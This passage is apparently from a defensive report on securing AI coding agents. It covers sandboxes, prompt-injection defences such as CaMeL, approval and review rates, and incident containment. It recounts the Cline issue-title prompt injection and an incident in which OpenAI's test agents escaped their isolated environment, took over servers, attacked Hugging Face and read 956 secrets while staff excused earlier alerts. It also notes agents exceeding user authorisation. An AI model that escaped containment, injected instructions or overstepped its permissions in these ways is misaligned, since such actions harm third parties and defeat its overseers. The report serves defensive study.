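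OpenAI's 2025 documentation for the hosted version of Codex describes a session with two phases. First, setup scripts install packages, with access to the internet and the company's secrets. Codex then removes the secrets and, by default, cuts off the internet before the agent starts. This is simple and strong, but an agent that later needs another package can't download it unless the company has allowed some internet access. A poisoned package can also do its damage during setup, when both the secrets and the network are available.

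These defaults change often, and a company may have changed them itself. In a few minutes, the company can test the ones it relies on by asking the agent to open an unlisted address, read a dummy key outside the project and push to the main branch. All three attempts should fail, and the failures should appear in the log.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Even with all of these limits, the model can still choose any permitted action after reading a stranger's text. Researchers have proposed designs that remove this choice. The best known is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025).

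CaMeL uses two models. One receives the user's request but none of the data, and writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order. The other reads the untrusted data and extracts what the program needs, such as a date or an address, but it can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and records where each value came from and who may see it. Before each tool call, it checks these records against a policy.

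For the refund bug, the program might read the issue, find the refund code, produce a patch and open a pull request. If the customer's email contains an instruction to publish the fraud rules, the model that reads the email cannot add that step. But the email can still influence the patch, because the patch is data. CaMeL protects the choice of actions much better than their content, and most of a coding agent's work is producing that content.

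Agents complete fewer tasks with this protection. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks involving email, banking, travel and chat, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for an undefended system. An earlier version of the paper reported 67%. Choi and colleagues measured a much larger drop when they tested strict tracking of untrusted data. They used a different model and set-up, so the size of the drop may depend heavily on the tasks and on how well the policies are written.

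The drawbacks could be even greater for programming. A debugging agent usually can't plan all its steps in advance, because it has to read an error message to find out which file to open next. That message is untrusted, so a strict policy wouldn't let it determine the next action. No major coding agent is publicly known to use CaMeL's full design.

The tracking is a form of information-flow control, which labels data and restricts where it can go. It can keep private data out of public places (secrecy) and untrusted data away from important decisions (integrity). Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft applied labels for both purposes to AI agents in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system can also keep untrusted text in a variable that the planning model doesn't read, so the text can't affect the plan.

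A simple secrecy rule would have stopped GitLost by preventing the agent from posting in a public repository once it had read a private one. Nobody would have had to judge whether the issue was malicious. The rule would also stop an agent from using private documentation to answer a public question, even if the company had set up the workflow to do that. In its account of the design, GitHub said it was planning controls based on whether a repository is public or private and on the role of a text's author. Rojas reports that the October release includes enclaves, restricted environments meant to prevent leaks in workflows that span several repositories.

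GitHub's specification already applies integrity labels to the notes and files that one run saves for another. It gives each run one of four levels, from "merged", the most trusted, down to "none". A run can load data from a more trusted level but not from a less trusted one, so an agent that has read a stranger's issue can't leave false notes for an agent that works only with merged code. The TanStack attack used a shared cache in much the same way. (The specification attributes this rule to the Bell–LaPadula model, which is about secrecy. The integrity version comes from a different model, by Kenneth Biba.)

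These labels control data that passes between runs, whereas CaMeL also tracks data within a run. The labels are more limited, but they fit the way programmers work because the agent can still read an error message and decide what to do next. For the payments company, the most useful rule of this kind is probably to let an agent that has read a customer's email write only to a draft pull request in the private payments repository. The email could still lead to a bad patch, but a colleague could reject it.

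## Human approval and code review

A colleague can reject a bad patch only if she notices that it is bad, and people who approve an agent's work often miss things. Approval can happen at two points. When an agent runs on a developer's own computer, the harness may pause before running a command and show her its text. She sees one step before it takes effect, usually while she is thinking about something else. A pull request reviewer sees the finished change, including the edited lines, the agent's description and perhaps the test results. He can judge the change as a whole, but he doesn't see what happened during the session unless he opens the log. If the agent sent a key to an outside server while fixing the refund bug, the edited lines wouldn't show it.

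### Approving commands

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most commands are harmless, and even a perfectly careful user would approve nearly all of them, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, but a plan gives them more to disagree with.

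In an experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, one approval prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had none of their own code at risk, so developers at work may be more careful. But even if developers refused twice as often, they would still approve almost three-quarters of the dangerous commands.

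Anthropic published these figures to support auto mode, in which an AI classifier checks commands instead of the user. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, however long the session had lasted. Claude Code asks the user again only after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of Anthropic's individual and team plans start in auto mode unless someone has chosen another default, and Anthropic plans the same for enterprise customers. A company that relies on its developers to check each command should find out whether they do.

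The classifier did less well in an earlier test on real mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes 52 cases in which Claude tried to do more than its user had authorised. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorised. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic says that auto mode is a big improvement for people who would otherwise turn off the prompts, but arguably worse for people who read every one. It recommends that people check high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

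### Standing permissions

A developer who is tired of approval prompts can turn them off for a certain kind of command. The harness saves this choice as a rule and applies it in later sessions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created such a rule for shell commands, and Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

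Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any use of an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter in practice allows almost anything, because a Python program can delete files, read keys or start other programs. If both figures are shares of all users, nearly everyone who has made a rule has made one of these broad ones. 62% of users have at some point turned off the prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off.

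A standing permission can outlast the reason for granting it. A developer may allow all Python commands while working on her own project, and the rule may still apply a month later when the agent is working on a stranger's code. *From Approval to Abuse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a repository's contents can influence which permissions users are asked to grant.

A company should therefore manage these rules like credentials, by keeping a list of them, narrowing them and deleting old ones. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules, but they apply again once the user switches to another mode.

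### Rules for merging

The payments company's agent runs in the provider's cloud, where nobody approves individual commands, so the main human check is pull request review. GitHub can make this review compulsory, but it splits the requirement into several settings. For example, according to GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets*, requiring changes to arrive by pull request doesn't by itself require anyone to approve them.

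| Rule | What it requires | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Someone opens a pull request for every change | Nobody has to read it |
| Approvals | A set number of reviewers approve | A thief approves from an employee's account |
| Code owners | An owner of the affected code approves | A thief uses the owner's account, or someone merges a change to the list of owners |
| Fresh approval | New commits cancel earlier approvals | The second reading is a formality |
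| Approval of the latest push | Someone other than the last person to push approves | A thief controls two accounts |
| Required checks | Chosen tests and scans pass | The pull request also weakens the tests |

Rules about commits added after approval matter more with agents than with people. A reviewer may approve a change but leave a small request, and the agent may then rewrite far more than the reviewer asked for. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that cancels the approval when new commits are added, so someone has to approve the work again.

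A repository administrator can undo all of these rules, or exempt chosen people, teams or programs from needing a pull request. When GitHub added these exemptions in 2021, it gave an automated process as an example of what might need one (*GitHub's Allow bypassing required pull requests (2021)*). A company that once exempted its release program should check its exemptions before it gives an agent the same identity, because the agent would be exempt too.

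Someone who steals a credential can do whatever its owner could. With ordinary write access, the thief can't change the rules but can approve pull requests from others, including the agent. With administrator access, the thief can switch off a rule, merge a change and switch the rule back on. An agent with the senior developer's OAuth token could do the same, but the dedicated app couldn't. If the company sets the rules for the whole organisation, a repository's administrators can't change them, but an organisation owner still can.

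GitHub doesn't let the person who gave Copilot a task approve the result, which keeps a second person in the process. When a programmer writes a change herself and a colleague reviews it, two people have normally read the code. If she could assign the task to an agent and approve the result, at most one person would have read it. Even with the rule, she may pass on the agent's work without reading it, leaving the reviewer as the only person who looks at the code. The company could ask whoever assigned the task to read the change before requesting a review, but GitHub can't check that they did.

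### Twice as many pull requests

These rules ensure that someone approves the change, but the quality of a review depends on how much time the reviewer has. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

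| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Pull requests with a human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with an AI review | about 19% | about 84% |
| Pull requests with written comments in a human review | about 39% | about 21% |
| Pull requests that a person approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

Developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as in early 2025. AI tools probably don't account for the whole increase, and He and colleagues' main estimate of the tools' effect is a factor of 1.46. The total number of pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total also grew, their number may have increased about ninefold.

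The share of pull requests that developers merged stayed roughly flat, and so did the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change. The flat revert rate is weak evidence that the missing reviews were unnecessary, because a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides that undoing the change is the best solution. A security flaw usually causes no trouble until an attacker finds it, and if the reviewer missed it, everyone else may too. Developers also fix many ordinary bugs with a new change instead of a revert. At this company, bug fixes per developer grew faster than pull requests as a whole, but He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new.

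Suppose that ten of a company's pull requests each month contain a hidden security flaw. Reviewers used to catch five of the flaws, but now they are busier and catch two. The company now merges eight flaws a month instead of five, but its revert rate doesn't change. He et al. appropriately conclude only that there was no sudden drop in quality, and they note that reverts miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

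The company in the study had no limits on spending on AI tools and was unusually keen to adopt them, so the shift in review may be smaller elsewhere. The study recommends that companies set targets for how thoroughly people review code as well as for output, and decide in advance which changes may be merged without human review.

### How people review agents' code

Public repositories show a similar pattern, but the headline figures can mislead. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in fairly popular GitHub projects. About 61% received no review, and AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest. A person took part in reviewing only 16%.

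Much of the apparent neglect of agents' pull requests reflects which projects use agents. When Duma and colleagues looked only at projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests and 35% of the people's went without review. By their counts, a human reviewer took part in about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. The content of the reviewers' comments differed more. About a quarter of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed test, compared with under 2% on people's. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much anyone has examined the code.

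Other studies disagree about how common unreviewed merges are. In *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79% of merged pull requests that people had made with AI got no review or comment from anyone else. But *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) finds that almost everything the typical project merges has been reviewed, whether an agent or a person wrote it. It calculates a rate for each project first, so a few very busy projects can't dominate the result. A company that requires approvals will look more like the typical project.

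In projects that merge some changes without review, *3100 Opinions* finds that people skip review for 69% of agents' changes to tests and 25% of their bug fixes. *3100 Opinions* suggests that these projects choose which changes to review according to risk. If so, many of them underestimate the risk of changes to tests, because a weakened test can let later mistakes through and the CI runner executes whatever code a test contains.

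It is harder to find out how many security flaws reviewers catch. They are more cautious when a pull request is explicitly about security. Based on the figures in *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), projects accepted about 77% of agents' ordinary pull requests but only 61.5% of their security-related ones. For pull requests written by people, the rates were 83.5% and 79.2%. This caution doesn't help if the flaw is in a change that nobody has labelled as security work, such as an edit to a refund page.

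*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran a code scanner on 675 security-related pull requests by agents and compared the alerts with the reviewers' decisions. The pull request with the most alerts was among those rejected. For the coding tool Cursor, the scanner found problems in 20% of rejected pull requests and 11% of accepted ones. This suggests that reviewers accepted some code with likely flaws, but the figures don't show what share of flaws reviewers catch, because a scanner can raise false alarms and a reviewer may reject a flawed change for some other reason.

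Agents also make different mistakes from people. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) found passwords or keys written into the code in 0.9% of agents' pull requests and 2.2% of people's, though the rate for Claude Code was 3.3%. Reviewers who are used to human mistakes may check for the wrong problems.

The payments company can measure its own catch rate by planting known flaws in a few pull requests and counting how many its reviewers find. Someone who knows about the test must be ready to stop the flawed code from being merged. With 20 planted flaws the result will be rough. If reviewers find 14, the true rate could plausibly be from about 48% to 85%. The company would still learn far more about its reviewers from this test than from its revert rate.

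### A second AI as reviewer

AI review is already common. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here's how to review them* reports that more than one in five code reviews on the site involve an agent. An AI reviewer can read every line of every pull request without getting tired, and it can catch routine mistakes before a person starts reading. GitHub recommends it for this purpose rather than as a replacement for developers.

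An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily save human reviewers time. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that after projects adopted Copilot as a reviewer, their maintainers dealt with about 14% more comments on each pull request and reviewed 10% more pull requests, partly because contributors submitted more work. This may suit a project that wants more contributions, but a company that adopts an AI reviewer to relieve overloaded staff could be disappointed.

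A second reviewer is most valuable when the two reviewers miss different flaws. If a person misses 30% of flaws, an AI misses 20%, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 6%. If the person instead misses every flaw that the AI misses, both will miss 20%, which is no better than using the AI alone.

Planted text can mislead both the coding agent and the AI reviewer, as with the detection job in GitHub Agentic Workflows. If the customer's email falsely claims that yen refunds need no upper limit and the agent believes it, an AI reviewer that reads the same email may believe it too. A reviewer's high score on ordinary bugs is weak evidence of how often it catches changes made by an agent that has been fooled. Using a reviewer model from another company helps with shared blind spots, but both models still read the attacker's text.

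Anthropic reduced this problem in auto mode by giving the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's actions, not the agent's explanations or the results of its tools. Hostile text in a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. This restriction also means that the classifier sometimes can't identify where a detail came from, such as the name of a job that the agent is trying to cancel.

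Only part of this design works for code review. The payments company could give its AI reviewer a developer's own description of the bug and leave out the email, the agent's summary and any instruction files from the branch. But the reviewer has to read the code, which can contain comments written to mislead it. The AI's approval therefore shouldn't count as a required approval for the refund code. It can reasonably count for changes that would do little harm if wrong, such as corrections to documentation that no agent reads as instructions.

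### Who answers for a merged change

If a refund is wrong, the payments company has to answer to the customer, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. Responsibility inside the company is less clear. The support worker opened the issue, a developer may have started the agent, the agent wrote the code, an AI reviewed it and another developer approved it. Each person could reasonably think that another person or the AI reviewer had checked the yen calculation.

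Reviewers want a specific person to be responsible for AI-written code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and found that most did not object to AI-written pull requests in themselves. They wanted a limited change, a reason for it that fits the project, evidence beyond the automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code after it was merged. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that most of the 239 practitioners surveyed initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, but described checking both in largely the same ways. These findings are self-reported and may not match what reviewers do in practice. The busy reviewers at He and colleagues' company may once have given similar answers.

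Some open-source projects have turned this expectation into a rule. Rahman and colleagues cite Hora and Robbes, who found AI policies in 118 of the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories they examined. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

A company can adopt a similar rule. The developer who starts the agent should answer for the change as if she had written it, so she should read it and be able to explain it before she asks for a review. If the support worker starts the agent, a developer should take over the change before review, since the support worker can't be expected to judge the code. The reviewer should answer for reading the change properly. This is fair only if both have enough time and can refuse a change without getting into trouble. If a manager demands twice as many merged pull requests without allowing more time for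 review, the manager should answer for much of what goes wrong.

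## Detecting a failure and containing it

Nobody is held accountable for a bad session that goes unnoticed. Such a session can look much like a good one, because the agent uses a valid credential, pushes to a branch it is allowed to write to and opens an ordinary pull request. To find the failure, the company needs records of what the agent did and someone to read them soon enough to act.

### Records of the agent, the employee and the network

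An investigator will want to know who asked for the work, what the agent did and where data went. How much of this a company can see by default depends on the agent. The table compares Copilot cloud agent, as GitHub describes it, with Claude Code on a developer's own computer, as Anthropic's 2025 documentation describes it:

| Record | Copilot cloud agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the commit | Copilot as author and the person who asked as co-author, with a signature | The developer as author, plus a line crediting Claude that she can turn off |
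| What happened in the session | A log that administrators can read, linked from each commit message | A transcript on her computer, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default |
| Central record | Events in GitHub's audit log | None until the company turns on telemetry; the text of prompts needs a second setting |
| Network traffic | Requests that the firewall blocked | Whatever the company's own proxy records |

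A company that uses Claude Code this way should turn on the telemetry before an incident. Otherwise, the only full record of a session is a file on the developer's computer, where a malicious package running under her account could edit or delete it.

Even a complete session log records what the agent asked its tools to do, but not everything a program did once it was running. If a test sends a key to an outside server, the log may show only that the agent ran the tests and that they passed. Network records fill this gap if they include successful requests, because a list of blocked requests doesn't show data that left through a permitted site.

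Records also expire. According to GitHub's 2025 documentation, an organisation's audit log keeps most events for 180 days but Git events, such as copying a repository, for only seven. Large customers can stream these events to their own storage as they happen and keep them longer. The company should do this if its plan allows, using storage that belongs to an account neither the agent nor its CI runner can log in to. Few people should be able to read the copy, because session logs sometimes contain working credentials.

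### The wfx-loot campaign

A credential that can change a repository can often also delete the evidence. On GitHub, write access is enough to delete a workflow run and its logs, though an app needs a specific permission to do it. An attacker exploited this on a large scale in November 2026, in a campaign that the security company Aikido named wfx-loot. The attacker had the same rights as an agent that works with an employee's token, although the incident was not an agent failure.

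The campaign began at about 12:45 UTC on 10 November, according to TecnoAndroid's *GitHub, 4.837 account violati per rubare segreti e chiavi cloud*. The attacker had stolen credentials for 4,837 accounts and used them to open a harmless pull request in each repository, to test whether the credential could write there. Help Net Security's *Check your GitHub repos* reports that 10,431 of these pull requests went to repositories that the account didn't own but could reach as a collaborator or a member of an organisation. In some repositories, the attacker then added a script that collected secrets from the CI runner. Afterwards the attacker reversed the change and deleted the run and its logs, often leaving only a missing number in the list of runs.

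Published figures for the size of the campaign vary widely because they count different stages:

| Stage | Repositories |
|---|---|
| Received the test pull request | 61,764 |
| Received the malicious change on the main branch (public repositories only) | 8,093 |
| Ran the script, as far as researchers could confirm | About 1,800 to 2,000 |

Only the test pull request is known to have reached tens of thousands of repositories, although Help Net Security writes in its opening sentence that the malicious script itself did. The figure of 8,093 comes from another security company, SafeDep, and appears in *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026).

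The accounts also differ on how quickly the attacker reversed each change. Help Net Security reports that it happened within a minute, while TechRadar reports in *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* that the clean-up finished "sometimes within a minute". SafeDep found that it usually took a few minutes, so one minute is probably the fast end of the range. Even five minutes is too short for a person to notice the change, understand it and stop it.

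An app's token lasts an hour, which is long enough for an attacker to change about 200 repositories at the rate implied by SafeDep's count of 8,093 in just under 40 hours. Even a thief who steals a token halfway through its life has time for several thefts, and each may produce new secrets that last much longer than the token. Short expiry is still worth having because it ends access that nobody has noticed, but it can't prevent the first theft.

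Narrow permissions would have helped more. In about 90% of SafeDep's cases, the attacker edited an existing workflow file, which the payments company's dedicated app has no permission to do. An attacker with only the app's permissions could still have added the script to the commands that run when someone installs the project's packages, which was the campaign's other main method, and would presumably have done so more often. But the app can't delete workflow runs, so the logs would have survived.

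Aikido found that 92% of the test pull requests were still open and took this as a sign that most owners hadn't noticed them, according to Cybernews' *Large-scale attack pushes secret-stealing malware to 65K+ GitHub repos*. Some of those repositories may be abandoned, and some owners may have left the pull request open as evidence. Even so, a title like "docs: dependency audit notes" is easy to ignore. An automatic alert would be more reliable than relying on owners to notice, and it would be fairly simple to set up because GitHub's audit log records when a workflow run is deleted. Most teams delete runs rarely enough to check each case.

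### How long the July intrusion went unnoticed

A fast alert is useful only if someone acts on it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while they were working on ExploitGym, the set of hacking exercises, in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Both companies later published timelines. The table combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), as summarised in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

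| Time (UTC) | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents get forbidden internet access | An internal OpenAI team sees some of it |
| 27 June | Agents scan OpenAI's research network | An alert goes off; on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage | Staff find that agents have taken over a package server, and take it offline |
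| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again, a day after the tests resume | No alert reported |
| 11 July, 04:38 | Agents obtain the first secrets from Hugging Face | Hugging Face's tools produce signals, but nobody connects them in time |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action | Hugging Face has cut off network access |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Agents are attacking OpenAI's own systems | An alert goes off at OpenAI |
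| 19 July, 17:37 | | OpenAI begins stopping the tests |
| 20 July | | OpenAI learns that its agents attacked Hugging Face |

The start date depends on what counts as the intrusion. OpenAI dates it from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet. Hugging Face's reconstruction starts on 9 July, when the agents were preparing the attack from another company's servers. In an extract quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face writes that the agents spent "roughly two and a half days" inside its infrastructure, which is consistent with the 58 hours between the first stolen secrets and the last recorded action.

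OpenAI had at least three earlier signs. The alert on 27 June is probably the most instructive, because the monitoring worked and the responders correctly traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym test. They also found that the agents were using the package server to pass messages to each other, but decided that the test could continue. Strange behaviour is easy to excuse in a test of hacking skills, and the responders didn't know what would follow. A company could make the same mistake with a coding agent if its staff assume that anything odd the agent does is part of its task.

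After the outage, OpenAI rebuilt the server, removed the shared credential and reported the flaw to the software's developer. According to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face*, the company believed it had fixed the problem. The agents were back on the internet less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. OpenAI had closed the route they used but hadn't changed the conditions that led them to look for one. The leaders of incident response also hadn't understood the significance of the agents' messages to each other.

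According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company discovered the attack when a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts connected the signals. But the training site TryHackMe explains that the busiest part of the intrusion fell on a weekend, and the system hadn't raised the alert's priority or called the on-call team, which delayed the response. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

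On Sunday 19 July, OpenAI first tried to stop the tests five and a half hours after the alert. During that time, the agents read 956 secrets from the system where OpenAI stored them, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down the family of research models mainly responsible, but it then found one more version running and shut it down on 29 July.

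OpenAI writes that its current monitor, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made this judgement itself, after it knew what to look for. Outside reviewers from Redwood Research and METR (2026), two organisations that study AI risks, examined the agents' behaviour, but their review did not cover OpenAI's investigation process, so the account of who noticed what inside the company comes only from OpenAI.

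### Waiting for the provider to report

Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, cut off the agents and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's connection to the attack came to light on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that the agents had collected. Hugging Face had already found two of them in its own investigation and cancelled them (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

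A smaller company might have found nothing and had to wait for OpenAI to report the problem. The provider has the session records and usually knows best where its agents have been, but it must notice the problem and then decide whom to tell. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI didn't name the other services involved but said it would notify their owners directly. The later technical report still calls one of them "Organization 1". A customer of that organisation can't tell from the report that it should check its own account, though there may be good reasons for withholding the name.

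The wait can be much longer than nine days. In one case, involving a Medicare portal, the access was in June 2026 and the notification came in September. GitHub keeps its Git records for seven days and Claude Code keeps its transcripts for 30, so both would have been gone by then unless the company had saved its own copies.

A contract can set a deadline for the provider to notify the payments company. The company should make sure that the clause covers unauthorised actions by the provider's agents as well as break-ins at the provider, because a narrow definition of "security breach" might leave out the agents' actions. The company still needs its own records, because a deadline that starts when the provider discovers the problem doesn't make the provider discover it sooner.

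### The order of containment

When the company has good reason to think that a session has gone wrong, it should take these steps in order:

1. *Stop the sessions.* This includes any CI jobs they started. A running session can do more damage and may be able to get a new token from the platform, so cancelling the current token isn't enough. The company should pause or disconnect the machine rather than erase it.
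2. *Revoke the credential.* Someone may have copied it, in which case stopping the agent doesn't stop the thief. The company must revoke the right one. Some of the tokens in the wfx-loot campaign belonged to an app that connects GitHub to the hosting company Fly.io, according to Cybernews, and a developer who changed only her password would probably have left such a token working.
3. *Preserve the evidence.* This comes after revocation because a thief with a working credential can delete logs, and before the repairs because rebuilding a machine destroys what was on it. OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among files it had preserved, and this is how it discovered the connection.
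4. *Rotate every secret the session could reach.* To rotate a secret is to replace it and cancel the old one. Doing this before step 2 could give the thief the new secrets too.
5. *Look for access that survives rotation.* The wfx-loot script could change a company's cloud settings so that outsiders' accounts remained trusted after the company had replaced every key. Someone has to find and remove these changes in each cloud account.
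6. *Check merged and published code.* This is slow, and the results are reliable only once nobody can keep changing the code.

In step 4, the list should include every secret within reach, whether or not it appears in the logs. The agents at Hugging Face scrambled the data they took, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Hugging Face found the rest after working out how to decode the data. Grafana Labs lost its repositories after missing a single credential.

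OpenAI's experience also shows why step 5 is necessary. On 13 July the agents stole a key that could create administrator logins for the package server. On 19 July agents running a different model found the key in files from the earlier attack and used it to become administrators again. On 20 July OpenAI's responders removed 22 accounts that the agents had created. Removing such accounts doesn't help for long if the attacker can still create more.

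The code check has to cover more than the main branch. In an attack on Trivy, a widely used security scanner, the attacker changed 76 of 77 version labels to point to malicious code, according to CrowdStrike's *From Scanner to Stealer*. Someone who read only the latest source code would have missed this. The wfx-loot script also got into published packages because some projects release new versions automatically. In more than 100 repositories, the attacker behind it put the script into workflow files left by GhostAction, a campaign from the month before. The owners had apparently never removed those files.

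Some investigators prefer to watch an intruder for a while before cutting off access, because the intruder may have other ways in that nobody has found yet. This can make sense with a patient human spy, but it is hard to justify when a theft takes a minute or when agents can read 956 secrets in one afternoon.

The order can also change with the circumstances. If the company already knows which key was stolen, it should replace that key at once. A company whose packages run on other people's machines should withdraw a malicious release before it finishes the clean-up. Other organisations can sometimes help to limit the damage, and a quick response can still prevent the misuse of a stolen secret. PyPI's *Token Exfiltration Campaign via GitHub Actions Workflows* (2025) describes how the main registry for Python packages cancelled publishing tokens that attackers had stolen from GitHub, with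 no sign that anyone had used them on the registry.

Staff will hesitate to revoke a credential if doing so stops other people's work. If the agent uses the senior developer's token, revoking it may interrupt other tools that depend on it, and someone may want proof first. Suspending a dedicated app stops only the agent, so the company can do it on suspicion alone.

When Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, the commercial models it tried first refused because their safeguards treated the attack commands in the logs as an attempt to launch an attack. Hugging Face then used an open-weight model on its own servers, which also meant the analysis didn't send the stolen credentials outside the company. A small company may not have the hardware for this, but it can check in advance whether its usual model will analyse such logs and, if not, choose an outside specialist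 to call.

### A Friday afternoon at the payments company

Suppose the customer's email about yen refunds contains a prompt injection, and the agent writes a test that sends the test database's key to a stranger. The database holds copies of real customer records. The company's CI runner automatically runs the tests on each new branch, and nobody has set up an alert for unusual network traffic.

| Time | Event |
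|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | The agent starts work on the refund bug |
| 16:14 | The runner runs the new test, which sends out the key |
| 16:20 | The agent opens a pull request |
| Monday, 09:30 | A developer begins her review and notices the test |
| 09:35 | She stops the agent's sessions and CI jobs |
| 09:40 | An administrator suspends the app |
| 10:10 | They finish copying the logs |
| 11:00 | They replace the database key |
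| 15:00 | They finish looking for new database users and other remaining access |
| Tuesday, 12:00 | They finish checking the code |

The stranger could use the key from 16:14 on Friday until 11:00 on Monday, a total of 66 hours and 46 minutes. For 65 hours and 16 minutes of that time, or 98%, nobody knew anything was wrong. The agent's own token expired at about 17:00 on Friday, but the database key had no expiry date, so it still worked. Replacing the key twice as fast after the developer noticed the test would have shortened the exposure by only 45 minutes.

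Suppose the runner's network log triggers an alert for connections to unfamiliar addresses. Elastic, which sells detection software, bases its own alerts for this kind of attack on what a program does, such as reading credentials or contacting an unusual server. If the alert reaches someone at 16:20 on Friday and the response takes the same 90 minutes, the exposure falls to 96 minutes. Most of that time is spent replacing the key, so practising that step becomes worthwhile once the alert is in place. If the company can replace the key ten minutes after the alert, the exposure falls to 16 minutes.

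But a stranger with a script could copy a small database in the first minute, before anyone could read the alert. The company can prevent that loss only by keeping real customer records out of the test database.

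## How a failure passes from one link to the next

The stranger in that example got the database key because several links failed in turn. Something similar happened in February 2026 to Cline, which makes a popular open-source coding agent of the same name, when someone published an unauthorised version of its command-line tool.

### From an issue title to an npm package

On 21 December 2025 Cline added a workflow that used Claude to sort new issues on GitHub. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run shell commands. The workflow copied the issue's title into the prompt, so a stranger could add instructions to the prompt. The agent's GitHub token let it read the repository and write to issues but not push code, and the job held none of the tokens Cline used to publish its software.

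Cline's triage job shared a cache with the rest of the repository. CI runners store downloaded packages in a cache so that later jobs start faster, and on GitHub any workflow on the main branch can read and write the same cache, even if it doesn't need it. Cline's nightly release job loaded its packages from this cache. Anyone who could run a program in the triage job could therefore leave altered packages for the release job, which held the tokens for publishing to npm and two extension marketplaces.

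The security researcher Adnan Khan found this route in late December. His *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026) explains that GitHub had recently changed how it clears full caches, so an attacker could replace the genuine contents within minutes instead of waiting for a daily clean-up. Khan also found that the tokens for nightly test versions could publish real releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, npm ties it to the package, and Cline used the same publisher and package for both kinds of release.

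Khan reported the problem on 1 January and followed up several times. Cline didn't act until he published his findings on 9 February. It then removed the workflow within 30 minutes and began to replace its tokens, but it deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one working.

At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool. The program was identical to the previous version, but the package now had an installation script that installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. An outside monitoring service run by the security company StepSecurity flagged the release at 11:40, according to *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026). Cline published a clean version almost eight hours after the bad one, which had been released in the middle of the night in California.

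### How much of the chain is proven

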